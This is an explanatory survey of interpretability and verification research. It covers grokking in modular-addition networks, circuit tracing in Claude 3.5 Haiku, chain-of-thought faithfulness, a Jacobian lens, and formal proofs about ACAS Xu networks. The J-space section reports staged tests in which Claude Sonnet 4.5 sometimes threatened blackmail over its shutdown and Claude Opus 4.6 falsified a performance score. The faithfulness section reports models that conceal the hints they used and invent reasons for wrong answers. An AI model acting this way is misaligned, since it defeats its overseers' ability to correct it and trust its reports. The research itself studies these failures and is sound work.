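Five hours after nine o'clock, it is two o'clock. A clock face starts again after 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2, the remainder after dividing 14 by 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and any other whole number can take the place of 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had presumably memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it suddenly began to get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

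Nanda and his colleagues found that the finished network treats numbers as angles. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle A by two values, cos A and sin A, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combines two angles using the school identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

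For 9, the cosine and sine are 0 and −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87 for their sum, which is the point at 60°, or two o'clock. The network never has to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° are the same point.

To find the answer, the network gives each candidate C a score of cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 when C matches the sum and lower otherwise. If the sum on the clock is 2, the score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side.

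With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring points are only about 3° apart, so the runner-up would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore uses five circles, on which each number is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places further round than the one before. On the first circle, an answer that is 8 too high is next to the correct one, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn, and it scores 0.998. But on some of the other circles it is far away. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and the answer that is 8 too high gets about 1.4.

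### Interventions on the small network

Nobody programmed the network to use trigonometry, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that it does. They found the same repeating waves throughout the network. For 433 of its 512 units, a simple formula built from the sines and cosines of one circle accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's output. These patterns might still have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers altered the network and measured its loss on all the sums.

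| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | Rises by 3%, with no change in accuracy |
| Remove any one of the five circles from the final scores | Rises sharply |
| Remove everything except the five circles from the final scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the cosines and sines of the five circles in the units' output | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those cosines and sines and keep the rest | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

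The network depends on the five circles and works slightly better when everything else is removed. This is close to complete mechanistic knowledge, although the formulas fit the other 79 units less well.

The mechanism also explained the grokking. Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network saved during training and measured how much each relied on the circles. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. The circles took shape between then and pass 9,400, but the loss on new sums hardly moved, so a test score would not have revealed this progress. After pass 9,400, the network discarded its memorised answers and the loss on new sums fell suddenly. The training program penalised large weights, and the circles needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. But the researchers could not predict when the sudden fall would come. Others have since used mechanisms found in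 small networks to shorten proofs about those networks.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained many similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used another method, which they named the Pizza because it works inside the circle rather than around its edge.

To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the Pizza method takes the point halfway between them. This point lies on the straight line from 1 to 7, as do the halfway points for 8 and 6, 11 and 3, and every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the halfway point. This requires only averages and absolute values, which ordinary units produce easily. The Clock method has to multiply cosines by sines, and it does this with *attention*,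 the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another.

The Pizza method has trouble when two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 9 and 3, although the sums are 2 and 12. No two numbers are exactly opposite when there are 59 of them, but some pairs come close. Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, and it got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right. It always failed when the two numbers were certain distances apart, as expected from the method. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, and with all its circles it made no mistakes.

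Both kinds of network were 100 per cent accurate, so nobody could have told them apart by checking answers. Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores instead. In a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When they isolated one circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

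Small changes in design determined which method a network learned. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, and greater width favoured the Pizza. Many networks used neither method. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out in detail how those networks add.

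An explanation of one network may therefore no longer apply after retraining, even if the test score stays the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different circuits are versions of one more general algorithm, which offers some hope that explanations carry over better between networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric method in a quite different network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail matters. Both put the numbers on circles, but only someone who knows which method a network uses can predict whether it will have trouble with numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle.

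### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, is far too large for anyone to examine unit by unit. Its units are also hard to interpret, because a single one typically responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a way round this in *Circuit Tracing*, which works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers train a second network, the *replacement model*, to imitate the units of the original. It is built from *features*, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them.
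2. They run the replacement model on one prompt. Where it fails to match the original, they add a correction that nobody can interpret. They copy the attention patterns from the original without explaining them.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram with features as points and influences as arrows. Unlike feature attribution, the graph shows steps between the inputs and the answer.
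4. They remove the weakest parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.
5. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to the prompt "36+59=" and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a child remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

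This method needs no carrying. In this simplified picture, though, the estimate must be within 5 of the correct sum, because an estimate of 89 would give 85.

The evidence for the last-digit path is good. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 is from 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to add.

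The rest of the model is much less clear. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The researchers published examples chosen from their successes, which show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. The graphs are particularly weak on attention. In one of the other examples, the graph omits a crucial step that depends on where the model directs its attention. The same method would probably miss part of the Clock, which uses attention to multiply.

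### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum and then asked it to explain briefly how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The attribution graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone.

The reply gives a sound reason to believe that the answer is 95. But it is not a *faithful explanation*, which would report what actually produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate routes. Its training text contained many human explanations of carrying, and it learned to produce similar ones. No text described the two paths it uses to add, which formed as training adjusted the weights until the sums were right.

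This explanation could not have influenced the answer, because it came afterwards. *Reasoning models* write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and the answer can depend on that text. One might therefore expect the text to be more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests of this, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer.

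In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic adapted a different test from a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to either the right answer or a wrong one. One hint mentioned a Stanford professor who favoured a certain option, and another placed an answer in what looked like data attached to the question. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

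According to Anthropic, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including one in which the model was told it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude did so 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions.

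Chen and colleagues thought that training on harder problems might make a model's written reasoning more faithful, because the model would rely on it more. Faithfulness rose at first, but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. They also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

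These results show that a chain of thought can leave out the decisive cause of an answer. They don't show that the models were hiding anything, since a model may be no more able to report the effect of a hint than how it adds. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that on harder tasks a model may have to write down the reasoning it uses.

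### Faithfulness in 2026

More recent figures vary widely. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. In 55.4 per cent of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In 11.8 per cent, neither did. The hint was therefore acknowledged somewhere in almost nine cases out of ten, far more often than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, but someone who read only the answers would have missed most of these acknowledgements.

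Part of the difference may come from the hints. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's other reasoning, which may give it more to write about. The scoring matters too, because researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a chain of thought acknowledges using a hint. Claude 3 Opus finds much less faithful reasoning than Claude Opus 4.8 does in the same R1 transcripts. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of hint and the judge.

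The problem persists in newer models. Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. This contradicts Anthropic's documents for several models from 2025, which stated that those models hardly used such hints any more. Several companies now show outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought, which makes the test harder to interpret.

Other researchers look inside the model for signs of the hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to predict whether the model would use the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were as accurate as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than that language model. So in at least some cases, the hint's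 influence can be detected inside the model before the reasoning begins. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to trace, layer by layer and word by word, where the written reasoning differs from the internal computation.

Training can make a model's explanations less faithful or more so. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic questions with hints, 75 per cent of which were correct. A model could score about 75 per cent just by copying the hints. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Several modified training methods improved its faithfulness, to varying degrees. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which shortcut to look for.

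### Could another explanation fit as well?

Looking inside a network also has problems. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's usual standards. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

One such function, "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Someone could describe the calculation as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both descriptions give the right output for all four combinations of inputs. Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit in a network could likewise have several interpretations, and that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour. Researchers sometimes start with an algorithm and search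 the network for it, but several algorithms also passed the usual causal tests for this.

This is more worrying than the difference between the Clock and the Pizza, which are methods that different networks use. Here, several explanations describe the same network, and each passes the experiments meant to confirm it. An intervention can refute an explanation, but if an explanation passes the test, competing explanations may pass it too.

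One reply is that researchers can add more kinds of test. Zhong and colleagues distinguished two methods that gave identical answers by examining the pattern of scores, and Méloux and colleagues themselves point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Another reply is that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. If two explanations predict the same effect for every change to the network, an engineer can use either. If their predictions differ for some change, she can make that change and see what happens, unless nobody has thought of it or nobody can make it safely. Language models have far more behaviour to constrain an explanation, but also vastly more candidate explanations, so it is unclear how far the result extends to them.

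Researchers normally look for one circuit per task, which assumes that a model handles every example of the task in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different versions of one task often share few connections, and that a circuit found from one version may explain another badly. An average over all the examples could therefore describe a mechanism that the model uses for none of them. The paper proposes grouping examples that the model processes similarly and finding a circuit for each group. These groups are also hypotheses that need testing.

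### Methods that misled

Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism because they use the wrong mathematics. Small networks can learn both to add and to multiply modulo a number, but those that multiply seemed to need every possible wave instead of a few. This suggested that their method was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent complexity to an analysis designed for addition.

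The right analysis puts the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If the numbers are placed around a circle in that order, multiplying two of them means adding their steps from 1. For example, 2 is two steps from 1 and 4 is four steps, so their product is six steps around, which is back at 1. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Putting the numbers in this order reveals the same kind of sparse waves in the network as in addition. Failing to find a simple mechanism is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

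Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, so they can also show a mechanism that the original model lacks. Interventions on the original are meant to catch this, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that their technique holds some earlier internal values fixed, which guarantees that certain effects will agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from 1995 to 1998.

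A network can be described in ways other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers in the 1990s grouped the internal values of earlier networks into a small number of states and tracked how each input moved the network from one state to another. Circuits have since attracted far more interest. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one layer that did one task. For large models, most recent tools sacrifice completeness to show part of the computation quickly.

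### The J-space

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published one such tool in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's internal values into a list of words. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ stands for the internal values at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer. J is a table of numbers that shows how much a small change in each value at layer ℓ changes each value at the end. They average over 1,000 prompts so that the table reflects what a pattern generally makes the model say, and not what it happens to do in one context. Multiplying the current values by J replaces all the later layers with one simple step. The model's usual method of converting its final values into words then gives a ranked list of the words that those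 values tend to make it say, now or later.

The researchers call the patterns behind these words the *J-space*. In an arithmetic example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

Such a list could reflect what Claude is computing without affecting its answers, so the researchers swapped patterns to see whether the answers changed. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the list before the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

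The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed it, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. In another experiment, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, but it wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

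This may help explain the model's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. If the features for a sum near 92 and a sum ending in 5 lie outside the J-space, the model could use them to add without being able to report them. This is a conjecture, because the two studies examined different models with different methods.

Anthropic has also used the lens to look for misconduct. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, although suppressing the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways. During an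 audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it wrote the figures.

A finding like this can justify a closer look even if nobody understands the whole model. A clean list is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. The model also continues a passage in Spanish while "French" is on the list, because it does this by a route outside the J-space, and a model could do something harmful in the same way.

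## Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Researchers who test a network or look inside it examine a limited number of inputs, but a proof can cover every input in a stated range. The standard example is a set of small neural networks for keeping drones away from other aircraft. Computers can prove facts about these networks without anyone understanding how the networks work, though these facts are much weaker than a guarantee that the drone will not crash.

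### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", which means the drone can carry on, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose safe vertical separation, and the previous instruction.

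The designers began with a mathematical model of an encounter between aircraft and used it to calculate a score for every instruction in millions of situations. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers removed entries where the scores changed smoothly, but 600 million numbers remained, taking up more than 2 gigabytes. This was still too large for the older computers already certified for aircraft, which needed something under about 120 megabytes. Any modern computer can hold 2 gigabytes, but certifying new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive.

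Julian and his colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. When trained with the usual measure of error, the network gave the same turning instruction as the table only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. The best two instructions often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. When the researchers penalised such errors more heavily, agreement rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes. In simulated encounters it did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because it smoothed out the jumps between the table's neighbouring entries.

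Running a single large network took longer than consulting the table, so the designers replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through 300 units in six layers, and outputs a score for each of five instructions. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes another way to save space, which is to store the table as a graph of yes-or-no questions, with no neural network.

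Each entry in the original table followed from the model by a known calculation. A network's scores are not derived this way, because the network was only trained to approximate the table. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives scores for the infinitely many situations between those tested.

### One property, stated exactly

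Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that can prove properties of these networks. One property is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never answers "clear of conflict". A computer needs numbers for "directly ahead" and "towards", so the researchers defined the situation by five conditions:

- 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet;
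- −0.06 ≤ direction of the intruder ≤ 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4° of straight ahead;
- difference in heading ≥ 3.10 radians, where exactly opposite headings differ by π, about 3.14;
- speed of the drone ≥ 980 feet per second;
- speed of the intruder ≥ 960 feet per second.

For every input that meets these conditions, the network must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

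Reluplex looks for a counterexample, an input that meets all five conditions and for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score or is tied for the lowest. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the range.

Katz and colleagues checked this on 42 of the networks. They left out three that cover cases where the previous instruction was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for about a minute or more. The property held in all 42, and the proofs took 7.8 hours in total, an average of 11 minutes each. Other properties gave more varied results:

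| Situation | Required answer | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Holds in all 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone | Not "clear of conflict" | Holds in all 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Holds in 41 networks, undecided in 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
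| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" not the worst option | Holds in 1 network, fails in 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Undecided in the one network tried | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous instruction "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails in the one network tried | 11 hours |

In the last case, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the engineers intended to retrain the network.

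### Splitting into cases

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), a common function known as ReLU. A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" when z is negative. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula, and computers solve linear inequalities quickly, but the number of possible patterns makes the problem hard.

Consider a network with two units, whose output is

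ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to track the range of each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. That is true but not good enough. It ignores the fact that the two units are never on together, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive.

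Splitting the problem into cases recovers this fact. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, which completes the engineer's proof.

300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

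Solvers can nevertheless skip most of the patterns. Tracking the ranges often shows that a unit is always on or always off for the inputs in question. Reluplex also lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often narrowed the ranges enough to settle the rest. For the head-on property, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits across the 42 networks, or about 1,240 each. Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simpler questions, allowing four hours for each question. The best of these solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

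Newer programs often need fewer cases because they calculate better bounds. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units in the small network gives an upper limit of

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the bound is exact without any splitting. Keeping the bounds as formulas in x₁ and x₂ preserves the connection between the two units, which is lost when each unit has only a range of numbers.

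### What verifiers could do in 2026

Programs that prove properties of networks are called verifiers, and their developers compare them in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. In 2017, some of these questions took days to settle, and attempts to settle others did not finish.

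Speed matters because a proof covers only one exact set of weights. If engineers retrain the ACAS Xu networks, the old proofs no longer apply, just as a driverless car's safety record does not strictly carry over to new software. But the engineers can rerun all 186 checks in six hours at most, whereas building a new driving record takes months.

Results for larger networks depend heavily on the question. Most questions about image classifiers concern *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph changes the network's answer. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 80 per cent of 200 such questions about networks with a few million weights, after the organisers of that test had removed the easiest ones. It also settled all 18 questions about a network with 138 million weights, though some of those allowed only a few pixels to change. It found counterexamples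 to 36 of 45 robustness claims about networks that recognise traffic signs, and no verifier proved any of the others.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network correctly sorted 83.5 per cent of small photographs into ten categories. A verifier could prove that, for 66 per cent of the photographs, the network's answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. A network trained to withstand changes four times as large was correct on only 57 per cent of unchanged photographs and provably robust for 35 per cent.

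In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published non-binding guidance on machine learning that assists crews or works alongside them. The agency asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training, and the behaviour of the finished model in the conditions where it will operate. Proofs can supply part of the evidence about behaviour. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace contributed a realistic test to the competition, using networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft component has left. One type of question is whether the estimate stays within an expected range when the sensor readings do. Seven verifiers settled all 62 questions about these networks and found that 17 of the properties did not hold.

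### Does the specification describe safety?

The ACAS Xu results show that a precise specification can fail to capture what its writers wanted. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder was far away and slow. It failed in 35 networks, but the engineers later decided that the property was wrong. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous instruction, so a drone that is already turning may get another instruction to turn.

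A network can also satisfy a property that guarantees very little. In the head-on property, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are already at the same height, the proof guarantees an instruction that comes too late to help much. The property is still worth checking, because a network that output "clear of conflict" there would be badly wrong, but the proof does not show that the drone would have turned earlier.

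Avoiding a collision depends on a series of instructions and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of an ACAS X table, in which other researchers had looked for starting positions from which no collision could occur. Some verifiers can now analyse a network together with the machine it controls. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the example of a network that must keep a car at a safe distance for a certain time. A proof that it does so is closer to what people mean by safety, but also requires a model of how the car responds.

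### Sensors, arithmetic and faulty verifiers

The proofs also assume that the network receives the true distance, direction and speeds. Real sensors are imprecise, so ACAS Xu considers several possible positions for the intruder, weights them by how likely they are, and chooses the instruction with the best average score. A property that holds for each position separately may fail for the average. Suppose that two positions are equally likely and the network gives these scores, where lower is better:

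| Position of the intruder | Turn left | Clear of conflict | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

"Clear of conflict" has the best average, even though it is not the best option in either position. A verifier could prove that the network never ranks it first in either position, but the system would still select it.

Computer arithmetic causes a different mismatch. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶. Subtracting first gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different scores from the same network. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic and checked regularly for accumulated errors, but Katz and colleagues say these checks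 did not guarantee correct results. The developers of PyRAT, one of the three verifiers that settled every ACAS Xu question, say its bounds allow for rounding.

Rounding caused trouble for the organisers of the competition too. They used to accept counterexamples that broke the specification's conditions by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that one verifier could then prove a property while another found a counterexample, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the conditions exactly and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. They concede that a case very close to the boundary may still give a different result on another system.

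Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. On the main set of tests, the organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the fourth-placed verifier and 955 from an early prototype. Anyone can check a claim that a property fails by running the network on the counterexample, but a claim that it holds is harder to check because it may rest on thousands of cases inside the program. Some tests therefore contain hidden counterexamples, or questions whose answers the organisers know in advance. On the other tests, nobody would notice if every verifier wrongly reported that a property held.

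The second-placed program, Vibecheck, illustrates the problem. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which generally means that an AI system wrote most of the code from instructions in ordinary language. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it on the main tests. This good record is empirical knowledge about the verifier, and everyone who relies on Vibecheck's proofs also relies on that record. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

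### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

A list of 52,080 case splits proves that a property holds but gives no reason that anyone could apply to another network. The ACAS Xu proofs therefore provide formal knowledge but almost no mechanistic knowledge. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it.

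Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. They found that a network does this by directing its attention to the largest number and copying it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 21 gets about 3.4 times as much as 20.

With four numbers there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. Gross and colleagues therefore wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, most of which used some of their knowledge of the mechanism. For example, because the order of the four numbers hardly affects the answer, they could allow for the worst possible order and check only lists with at most three different numbers: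 the largest, the last and one other. The table gives the average results for some of the strategies.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's parts separately, on lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in calculating the bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

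Understanding the mechanism made the proofs millions of times shorter, though the shorter proofs guaranteed less. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate account of the mechanism tended to give better guarantees, but Gross and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. They also trained 604 more networks on lists of other lengths, and the approach worked on those too.

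The method failed on the parts of a network that the researchers could not explain. Every network contains small contributions that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. Suppose there are 100 of them, each at most 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but they could add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network is almost always right, but the proof fails. In larger networks these worst cases build up from part to part. Even in the small transformers, the weakest proof strategies could guarantee an accuracy of only about three in a million.

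*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations. A researcher converts an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed accuracy, and a good explanation should give a high guarantee from a short calculation. This would help when several explanations of one circuit pass the usual tests, since some may support better proofs than others. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried the method on networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, a task related to modular addition. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, while earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee.

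### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, has tried to avoid the worst-case assumption by giving up on proof. Its researchers want to calculate a good estimate of a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on a large sample of inputs. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the main idea in 2022, which is to assume that two quantities are independent until someone finds a reason why they are related, and then revise the estimate. For the 100 small errors, this gives a typical total of 0.1 instead of a worst case of 1.

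An estimate like this would be most valuable for rare failures. By the rule of three, people need about 3 million tests without a failure to show that it happens less than once in a million uses. Suppose a harmful output requires two units to be on together, and each is on for one input in 1,000. If the units are independent, people can estimate the failure rate at one in a million without having to observe a failure.

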